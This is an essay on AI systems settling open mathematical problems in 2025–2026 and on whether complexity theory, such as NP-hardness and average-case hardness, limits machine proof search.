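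A mathematician can also be the checker. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to work on a 42-year-old question about whether a popular optimization method always settles on the best value. ChatGPT kept giving him false proofs, but he found useful steps in each one before its first error and fed them back into the model. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. This works well if the checker is an expert and there are only a few dozen attempts, but people could never check the millions of attempts needed for training.

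### First Proof

Olympiad problems have known solutions and are designed so that a talented teenager can solve them in an hour or two. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set a harder test called First Proof, with ten questions from their own unpublished research, so the answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Anyone could submit AI solutions within a week, and across all the entries the models solved more than half of the questions.

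OpenAI estimates in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its model's ten attempts have a high chance of being correct. It had at first also thought the attempt at the second problem was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. The model, which was still in training, solved two problems early on and at least three more as training continued.

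People sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and passed work back and forth between it and ChatGPT for checking and style. For some problems, they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI admits that this was not a properly controlled evaluation, so the people who chose what to retry and submit deserve part of the credit for the five successes.

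Checking the solutions was the bottleneck, and Castelvecchi reports that only one had a Lean verification and that three months later nobody knew whether some of the others were correct. Reactions at the time were cool, and Howlett (2026) concluded in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". The organizers followed this pilot with a stricter round on a broader range of problems, and Scientific American described the models as useful but "deeply flawed" research assistants. It also noted that the companies' internal systems had done far better than their public ones in the pilot.

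### Two counterexamples

The first AI result that mathematicians generally regarded as historic disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed well over a thousand problems. In 1946, he asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement has many more such pairs than a square grid. More precisely, for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs should be less than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

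In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. According to the company's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof did not give a value for δ, and mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. Nine leading mathematicians vouched for the proof in a companion paper, which also gives a streamlined human version. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

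Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, read the model's full output for the companion paper. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* relays Bloom's explanation that earlier researchers had mostly believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, while the model kept looking for evidence against it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much the prompt helped the model. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma later got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. That suggests the internal model didn't need unique abilities, although anyone repeating the experiment already knew the conjecture was false, which is a big hint.

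Two months later Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who would announce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), Pagel lists this among the year's AI results and notes that most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. It says that if a polynomial map on complex coordinates stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. A counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so anyone who has the map and the two points can check it by routine algebra, which is far easier than finding it.

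### From two hundred dollars to millions

On August 1, OpenAI announced results on ten further problems, obtained with an internal version of its model Astra. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the computation needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices. That is about $200 per problem, less than the cost of a few hours of a mathematician's time, but it excludes any problems the model failed to solve. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model then formalized the arguments.

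In September OpenAI spent far more on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down and produce infinite values. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes many models running in parallel for three and a half days, at a cost of millions of dollars. Astra, the model that had found the August results, only checked the answer. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which the breakdown occurs with no outside force acting on the fluid.

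Pagel compares systems like this to a research team. The systems propose a strategy and break the problem into smaller claims. Some AI agents supervise others and abandon approaches that aren't working. A human mathematician frames the question and guides the work. Running more agents allows more attempts, but still far too few for an exhaustive search.

### The 372 results of October 6

OpenAI's largest release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the release within days and give the following breakdown:

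- OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and had solved special cases of another 27%.
- Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 (21%) are counterexamples.
- 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.
- OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

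People contributed little to most of these results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI produced most of them by giving a single prompt to a single AI agent. But the company published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000.

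One of the most important results concerns the zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to the Riemann hypothesis, these zeros all have real part ½. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above ⅞. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most about x^(7/8), compared with about x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For x = 10¹⁶, the two bounds are roughly 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a person can easily check that it matches the intended theorem. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, which probably means it took much more than three hours of computation.

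Other results are harder to assess. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions depends on two other new theorems from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. The papers are also hard to read. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent her career on a problem that the release solved, and she found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. Lean had verified that proof, so its correctness did not depend on whether she could follow it.

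The proofs had grown longer very quickly. In May, Castelvecchi reported that AI models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages, and a Google DeepMind researcher told him that a hundred pages was out of reach for now. The October paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had already tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that this attempt had produced a new result about the zeta function. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the argument, and Claude worked with another Anthropic employee to formalize it in Lean.

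The successful attempt took about six weeks, according to a timeline in the four-page note that Alpöge published with the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) gives the dates as October 6 to November 16. The timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement about a method of the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, so a rival company's AI had supplied one of the earlier ideas.

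Stepanov's method proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. It uses polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity (x³, for example, has a zero of multiplicity three at x = 0). Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found one. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas, one of them new, that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge writes that there were tens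 of such moments and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone, because an exceptional mathematician shaped the whole process. Alpöge's own account supports the claim about his role, since he chose the approach. It is harder to establish that AI could not have succeeded without him. Claude's earlier failure is consistent with that claim, but the August and November attempts may have differed in the model, computation and ideas available, as well as in Alpöge's guidance. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used.

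A computer has checked every step of the proof. The archive contains 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments for human readers. To rule out an error in how the theorem was coded, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement. Other checks found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a missing proof.

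Alpöge himself has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to publish. He expected drastic simplifications, and the first came within five days. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a new version by Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, which proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six kernels accepted it. The ease of checking proofs helped here too, because Sernau's team could rewrite anything and use Lean to check whether the result was still a proof.

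A human mathematician may also have been close. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) mentions a draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and that other mathematicians are still working through. Masullo says it is far from ready.

On December 4, two weeks after Alpöge's announcement, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The proof constructs "exotic" spheres, which can be bent continuously, but not smoothly, into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. Lean checked the main result.

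### How often the search fails

With Claude's help, Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones mathematicians had solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, they solved about three a year, none with AI. In 2026, they had solved 13 by the end of November, all with AI. Her count doesn't include the problems that the same systems tried and failed to solve. Earlier in the year, Tao had warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

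A few teams have reported how many problems they tried. In January 2026, DeepMind researchers used Gemini to go through 700 of Erdős's problems that Bloom's website listed as open. They solved four and discovered that nine others already had forgotten solutions. In May, another DeepMind team tried its best agent on the 353 open problems that already had formal statements, and it solved nine. The following table compares these with the other trials for which the number of attempts is known:

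| Trial | Problems tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | 23 improvements on the best known solution | 34% |
| OpenAI at First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | at least 5 probably correct proofs | 50% |
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 solutions | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 results, about 234 of them full solutions | 9% (6% for full solutions) |

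The rates are not directly comparable. The First Proof questions were known to have been solved recently, while some of Erdős's problems have resisted experts for decades and others have received little attention. Success is also defined differently for AlphaEvolve, which only needs to beat a record. Leech and colleagues regard OpenAI's 9% on major open problems as "insanely impressive", although the company had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

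Failed attempts also raise the cost of each proof. In May, the DeepMind team reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that figure covers every problem tried, then at $300 each the 353 attempts cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. If OpenAI's model used as much computation on its October failures as on its successes, each success cost about eleven times the average for a successful attempt. Using the estimate by Leech and colleagues, that would be between $1,100 and $11,000. This is still cheap for research mathematics, where a single problem may occupy someone for years.

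Some apparent successes turned out to be failures. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who works with Price, announced that a language model had solved Erdős's problem 333 on its own. Within hours, another user of Bloom's website found that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. No proof checker could have caught this mistake, because a proof can be valid without being new. Ten days later, Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, which they confirmed with a formal proof checker, and nobody could find an earlier one.

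Formal checking has been much more reliable at catching errors in the proofs themselves. On November 20, Aaronson noted that several AI results without Lean certificates had to be retracted, but no results with certificates did. The false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted in July is an exception, unless one counts it as the discovery of a bug in Lean rather than a mathematical result.

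A successful search produces a proof that anyone can check, but a failed one provides almost no information. The statement may be false, its shortest proof may be enormous, or the model may have missed a three-page proof. For more than 3,600 of the problems OpenAI gave its model before the October release, nobody yet knows which of these is true.

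## Whether NP-hardness measures the difficulty of proving theorems

Complexity theory seems to explain failed searches better than successful ones. Many specialists would accept each of the following claims, but together they look contradictory:

1. Finding short proofs is an NP-hard problem.
2. Mathematicians find proofs in a reasonable time.
3. The mind is an efficient computer.
4. P ≠ NP.

Mathematicians often find proofs, but this doesn't show that P = NP or that the mind isn't a computer. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, such as finding a proof within a given length limit. Mathematicians could still be efficient computers that find proofs of many theorems.

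The contradiction depends on using "finding proofs" in two senses. In line 1 it means finding a proof of every statement that has a short one, while in line 2 it means finding the proofs that mathematicians have found. "Solving Sudoku" is ambiguous in the same way. Completing a Sudoku grid is NP-complete if the grid can be any size, but millions of people solve newspaper puzzles, which have 81 squares and which editors choose because readers can solve them.

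Separating the two senses makes it harder to argue from complexity theory, because if line 1 is about all statements, it may imply little about the particular ones mathematicians care about.

### The basic argument and its ancestor

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that it does tell us something about them. The two philosophers call their case the "basic argument". Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

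1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The complexity of the general problem, "does statement S have a proof from these axioms?", accurately measures how difficult it is to find proofs.
3. For the axioms that mathematicians use, the general problem has high complexity.
4. If a problem has high complexity, no computer that people can build and use will be able to decide arbitrary instances of it.
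5. So AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of one of the central goals of mathematics.

The idea is about fifty years old. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British Science Research Council that hopes for automatic theorem proving had failed because of a "combinatorial explosion" in the number of possibilities. A year later, the computer scientist Michael Rabin made the point more precise in an address called *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974). He relied on a theorem about Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. This theory can express that every number is even or odd:

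For every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1.

It can't express that a number is prime, which requires multiplication. In 1930 Mojżesz Presburger published an algorithm that decides whether any sentence of this kind is true. When programmers implemented it in the 1950s, it turned out to be too slow even for very simple sentences. Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that every other algorithm has the same problem. There is a constant c > 0 such that for any algorithm and any large enough n, some sentence of length n takes the algorithm more than

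2^(2^(cn)) steps.

If c were 1/10, a sentence of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸, and every ten more symbols would square that number.

Rabin raised the possibility that a general theorem prover would fail on rather short sentences "very often, perhaps even almost always", but the theorem doesn't establish this. It guarantees only that at least one sentence of each large enough length is hard, and an alphabet of 15 symbols allows more than 10¹¹⁷ strings of 100 symbols. Fischer and Rabin also proved that deciding sentences about the real numbers takes exponential time in general. Such sentences can express the theorems of Euclidean geometry, yet DeepMind's geometry system solved an Olympiad problem in 2024.

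Lines 3 and 4 are nevertheless well supported. No algorithm can decide provability in set theory, and even with a limit on proof length, the problem is NP-complete. Dean and Naibo also conclude that the parallel hardware that runs AI models can't get around such results. If an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps, a million processors can make it at most a million times faster, and adding 20 symbols to the input cancels this gain.

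### A hard problem with easy cases

The trouble is line 2, which moves from the general problem to open questions such as whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (the Goldbach conjecture). Any single question is trivial in the complexity theorist's sense, since some program prints the right answer. We could instead measure the complexity of a family of similar questions, but each question belongs to many families, and some may be much easier than others.

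Dean and Naibo raise this objection themselves and take it seriously. One of their examples is testing whether 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, where p is an odd prime. A special method works for these numbers but not for numbers in general. It starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the result and subtracts 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 2ᵖ − 1. The number is prime exactly when the remainder is 0 after p − 2 rounds. For 2⁵ − 1 = 31, the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so three rounds show that 31 is prime.

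A better example is SAT with at most two variables in each bracket. The bracket "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true. We can therefore choose a value for one variable and follow its consequences from bracket to bracket. If they lead to a contradiction, we try the other value, and if that fails too, the formula is unsatisfiable. If there is no contradiction, every bracket we reached is true, so we can keep these values and move on to the remaining variables. This takes polynomial time. The method doesn't work with three variables in a bracket, because making x false leaves "y or z", which doesn't determine the value of either variable.

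Many formulas are easy to solve even though they don't belong to any family with a known fast algorithm. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for errors in chip designs and software, and the solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables. Yet they fail on some much smaller formulas that researchers construct to be difficult. Both kinds of formula are instances of SAT, so the NP-completeness of SAT can't explain why one kind is easier.

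In a later summary of the paper, Dean and Naibo weakened line 2 to say that the complexity of the general problem "approximates" the difficulty of finding proofs. But an approximation is useful only if we know how far off it might be. In the paper they call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to statements that mathematicians are likely to formulate or find important. Rabin saw the need for something like this in 1974, but Dean and Naibo know of no systematic attempt to provide it. Without such a theory, line 2 is a conjecture about mathematical practice, and the theorems behind line 3 don't support it.

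Dean and Naibo have a better reply to another worry, that mathematicians look for informal proofs while the general problem is about formal ones. Writing out a formal proof is extra work, so the complexity of the formal problem might exaggerate the difficulty of finding an informal proof. They answer that finding the idea of a proof is usually much harder than formalizing it afterwards.

### Proofs that may be longer than necessary

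The problem sets a strict length limit, but mathematicians would be happy with a proof ten times longer than the shortest one. Atserias and Müller (2019) showed in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that proof search remains NP-hard when this limit is relaxed for resolution, the proof system behind most SAT solvers.

A proof system is automatizable if some algorithm can find a proof of every provable formula in time polynomial in r + s, where r is the size of the formula and s is the length of its shortest proof. The algorithm may output a proof of length s² or s¹⁰. The time limit also grows with the length of the shortest proof, so Haken's theorem about pigeons and holes doesn't rule out such an algorithm. Atserias and Müller proved that resolution isn't automatizable unless P = NP.

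Their proof translates a SAT formula F into another formula G, which says roughly that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. There are two cases:

- **F is satisfiable.** Then G is false, and resolution can refute it quickly. Take an assignment that satisfies F. It makes every bracket of F true, and the resolution rule derives only true brackets from true ones, so every line of the supposed refutation must be true. But a refutation ends with the empty bracket, which is never true.
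- **F is unsatisfiable.** Then refuting G would mean proving that F has no refutation of the given length. Resolution can do this only with an enormous proof, if at all.

Atserias and Müller could not prove the claim about unsatisfiable formulas for the most natural version of G, so they constructed a harder variant. If G has size r, its shortest refutation has fewer than rᶜ lines when F is satisfiable and more than 2 to the power of r^(1/d) when it isn't, where c can be as close to 1 as we like and d as close to 2. At the limiting values, a formula of size 10,000 would have a refutation of about 10,000 lines if F is satisfiable and would need about 10³⁰ lines if it isn't. An algorithm that automated resolution could therefore solve SAT by searching for a refutation of G and stopping after a polynomial number of steps.

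The theorem of Atserias and Müller assumes only P ≠ NP, so the SAT algorithm of October 2026 did not undermine it. That algorithm refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that SAT with three variables per bracket takes exponential time. Atserias and Müller mention a result by Mertz and colleagues that relied on this hypothesis, and that result no longer implies anything about resolution.

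Their method is harder to extend to the systems in which people do mathematics. *Failure of Feasible Disjunction Property for k-DNF Resolution* (2020) covers a somewhat stronger version of resolution, but *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) concludes that a similar approach is highly unlikely to work for strong proof systems. For some of these, the evidence against automatizability comes from cryptography. For instance, Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák showed that a powerful system of propositional logic is not automatizable if RSA encryption is secure.

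All this strengthens line 3 of the basic argument but does not affect line 2. The theorem is that any fast algorithm fails on some formulas, and it applies to the SAT solvers that engineers use every day.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

A stronger defense of line 2 would show that hard statements are common. This requires average-case hardness, which depends on how the inputs arise. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) defines a problem as easy on average for a given distribution of inputs if some algorithm never gives a wrong answer, outputs "?" on at most a fraction δ of the inputs, and runs in time polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. Reducing the failure rate from one input in a thousand to one in a million increases 1/δ a thousandfold, so the time increases by at most some fixed power of a thousand.

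Impagliazzo describes five worlds that are compatible with what mathematicians have proved. To compare them, he imagines that the teacher of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, a Professor Grouse, wants to humiliate his pupil with a problem that Gauss can't solve but to which Grouse can present the answer. The table adds what each world would mean for finding proofs, with "program" meaning an efficient one:

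| World | What is true there | Finding short proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equally useful | A program finds every short proof. |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but every NP problem is easy on average | Programs find nearly all short proofs, and it takes a long time to come up with a statement that defeats them. |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | People can easily generate statements that programs can't settle, but they don't know the answers either. |
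| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Someone can generate a theorem together with a short proof that no program will find. |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Two strangers can also agree in public on a theorem whose short proof only they know. |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Suppose Grouse multiplies two secret 300-digit primes to get N. He announces the theorem "N has a divisor greater than 1 and less than K", where K is slightly bigger than the smaller prime. He can prove it in a few lines by writing down that prime and doing the division. If a program could quickly prove every true statement of this form, it could also find the prime by repeatedly halving the range in which the divisor might be. So if factoring is hard on average, as RSA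 assumes, proving these theorems is also hard on average. This is a much stronger conclusion than NP-hardness gives, because nearly all of the statements would be hard.

Impagliazzo thought that Cryptomania was closest to the real world as far as anyone knew, although he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". But conjectures in mathematics aren't generated the way hard problems in cryptography are, such as by multiplying secret primes, so even in Cryptomania a program might prove every theorem mathematicians ask about.

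In Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average for every distribution that an efficient program can generate. If mathematicians are efficient computers, the questions they pose come from such a distribution, so an efficient program could determine, for nearly all of their conjectures, whether a proof of a given length exists. In the three harder worlds, the questions mathematicians ask could be either easy or hard.

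In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to think up, a complication that is particularly relevant to mathematics. Impagliazzo supposes that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes a day to think up and two days to solve, the second appears after three days. It takes six days to solve, so the third appears after nine. The time triples with each problem, so the tenth would appear after about 54 years. Research in Heuristica could therefore become infeasible after a few steps, even though each problem is easy relative to the time spent thinking it up.

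Defending line 2 in this way would require describing the distribution of statements that mathematicians work on and proving that it is hard. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, researchers had not yet found the right techniques for applying the theory to natural problems and distributions.

### A similar argument about learning

A more ambitious argument, about human abilities in general, has the same gap. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

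They consider an engineer who receives examples of situations and how people behave in them, and who has to find a program of limited length that picks a suitable behavior noticeably more often than chance. Their proof shows that a general method for doing this would also solve a problem known to be intractable. That problem is to tell, from examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, whether some short program always predicts the answer or every short program does hardly better than a coin toss.

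In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found the flaw. The proof needs a method that works for examples from any distribution that an efficient program can generate. Human behavior is one highly structured distribution. When people play chess, for instance, they follow the rules. A method might therefore work for human behavior and fail for the artificial distributions in the proof.

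Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human-like cognition" in the proof with "recognizing the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that learning to classify these images is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling one particular SAT formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete.

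He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" exactly, show that the actual distribution of human behavior is hard to learn, and account for the built-in assumptions of learning methods, which can suit one kind of data very well. Line 2 of the basic argument needs the same kind of repair for mathematical statements.

### What brute force can settle

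Besides relying on the theorems, Dean and Naibo looked at what automated methods had achieved by 2024 and found a pattern in the logical form of the results.

A Σ1 statement ("sigma one") says that some whole number n has a property that a program can check. A Π1 statement ("pi one") says that every n has such a property. "Some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes" is Σ1, and its negation, the Goldbach conjecture, is Π1. If a Σ1 statement is true, a program can confirm it by testing 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds an example. The same kind of search will find a counterexample to a false Π1 statement, but it will never end if the statement is true. Some conjectures are more complicated, such as the twin prime conjecture, a Π2 statement that for every m there is a larger n such that n and n + 2 are both prime.

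The Riemann hypothesis doesn't look like a statement about whole numbers, but Georg Kreisel showed in the 1950s that it is equivalent to a Π1 statement. Dean and Naibo refer readers to a simple version by Jeffrey Lagarias. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly if

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln H for every n ≥ 1.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. A computer could check such inequalities forever without proving the hypothesis.

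Dean and Naibo observed that automated methods had until then succeeded by brute force search, which generates candidates and tests them. They also observed that the statements involved were Σ1 and that none would count as a significant open question. They supported these observations with three cases.

**The Robbins problem.** In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations imply all the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of "or" don't matter, and the third is

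not(not(x or y) or not(x or not-y)) = x.

Steve Winker showed that it would be enough to derive that "x or y" equals x for some x and y. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found a derivation only 13 lines long. The successful run took eight days and 2.6 million attempts to rewrite expressions, after several weeks of failed runs with other settings.

In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored red and blue so that no three numbers of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c², but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Their formula has one variable for each relevant number, and the variable is true if the number is red. To keep 3, 4 and 5 from all being the same color, the formula includes (x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not-x₃ or not-x₄ or not-x₅). Simplification left 3,745 variables, which allow about 10¹¹²⁷ colorings. The solver needed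 more than four years of processor time, or about two days on 800 cores, and the proof took up over 200 terabytes.

An eight-dimensional cap set is a collection of points, each with eight coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line. Lines may wrap around from 2 to 0. The largest known example had 496 points until FunSearch, a DeepMind system similar to the later AlphaEvolve, found one with 512 after about 2.5 million rounds of writing and testing programs.

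The term "brute force" fits some of these cases better than others. FunSearch could have looked for a cap set in about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ collections of points, and it tried a vanishingly small fraction of them. Dean and Naibo acknowledge this, but they call the search brute because its methods were general and it made far more attempts than a person could follow. They admit that nobody had explained why it succeeded after trying such a small fraction of the collections, and ask whether the success might have been luck. A logician who commented on their summary agreed that AI won't have godlike abilities but didn't see why this should stop it from overtaking people. The logician wrote that mathematicians also do a kind of brute force search when they look for an idea. If any process of trying things and discarding failures counts as brute force, it is hard to see how people could find proofs without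 it.

### Checking the pattern against 2026

Dean and Naibo judged significance by lists such as the Millennium Problems, citing the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem as examples. AI systems have now settled both, so the observation that automated successes are insignificant no longer holds. It had already become doubtful in May, when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this qualitatively different from solving Olympiad problems, because a general-purpose system settled a prominent question on its own with a construction that experts had not found.

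The observation about logical form has a more mixed record. It fits the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, because the existence of an easily checked counterexample is a Σ1 statement. It doesn't fit the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Erdős made a claim about every large enough number of points n, so no single arrangement could refute the claim. The model had to show that suitable arrangements exist for infinitely many n, which no finite search through arrangements could show.

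A finite proof can cover infinitely many numbers if it contains the right general idea. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a square. Knowing that 1 + 3 + 5 is a square doesn't tell us that adding 7 will give another one. But if we try to prove the stronger statement that the sum is exactly n², each case follows from the one before, because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². Dean and Naibo expected automated provers to have difficulty finding the stronger statement, because there is no general way to work out in advance how complicated it has to be.

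They had also noticed a gap in their argument. For any statement S, "S is provable from these axioms" is Σ1, because a program can check a proposed proof stored as a single large number. A search through proofs can therefore settle S even when S is Π1 or more complicated. They conceded that "tomorrow's newspaper" could in principle announce that a machine had solved a Millennium-style problem this way, but thought it might be a long time before that happened.

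This concession is more damaging than they acknowledge. The Robbins problem asks about all structures that satisfy three equations, including infinite ones, and it counts as Σ1 in their analysis only because they restate it as a question about provability. The Riemann hypothesis also becomes Σ1 if we restate it that way. The distinction correctly identifies statements that a computer can settle by testing numbers. But a search through proofs can eventually find any theorem that has a formal proof, so we can't use logical form to predict which theorems machines will find.

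Dean and Naibo contrasted brute force with the ways people have usually solved famous problems, such as reasoning by analogy or bringing in ideas from an unrelated field. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that mathematicians found unexpected connections between elementary geometry and other ideas in an OpenAI model's solution. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also grew out of an analogy with curves over finite number systems. Its first version was far too long for any person to follow, and Dean and Naibo count such length as a mark of brute force. But a proof's length doesn't show how it was found. According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), the focus has partly shifted from how hard a problem AI can solve to how its proofs differ from human ones.

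In their summary, Dean and Naibo announced a sequel on further developments, including Gowers's project and AlphaProof. They also stated the conclusion of the basic argument more mildly, saying that settling significant open questions will remain inherently difficult. That is easier to defend than the claim that AI won't substantially reduce the difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with proofs that cost a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it tried before the October release, but P ≠ NP would be just as compatible with a failure rate of one in ten or one in a thousand.

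*On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) describes mechanized reasoning as a search with a budget and a probability of success, rather than a procedure that decides every statement. That probability depends on which statements mathematicians choose and how well the prover directs its search.

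## How mathematicians and AI systems narrow the search

Suppose a prover has ten plausible options at each step of a 30-step proof. That gives 10³⁰ possible routes, but only about a billion remain if the prover can discard eight of the ten options at every step. The branching set of partial attempts is called the search tree, and pruning means discarding branches without exploring them. People can try only a tiny number of routes in a lifetime, so they must prune heavily. In a talk called *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (Gowers, 2017), Timothy Gowers examined how they do it on a few example problems. He also said that within a few decades computers would probably surpass humans at finding proofs.

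### What makes a proof findable

Mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs, even though bounded proof search is NP-complete. This contrast was the starting point for the project Gowers launched in April 2022 to program human methods by hand. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, Gowers asks what about these proofs allows people to find them in a reasonable time.

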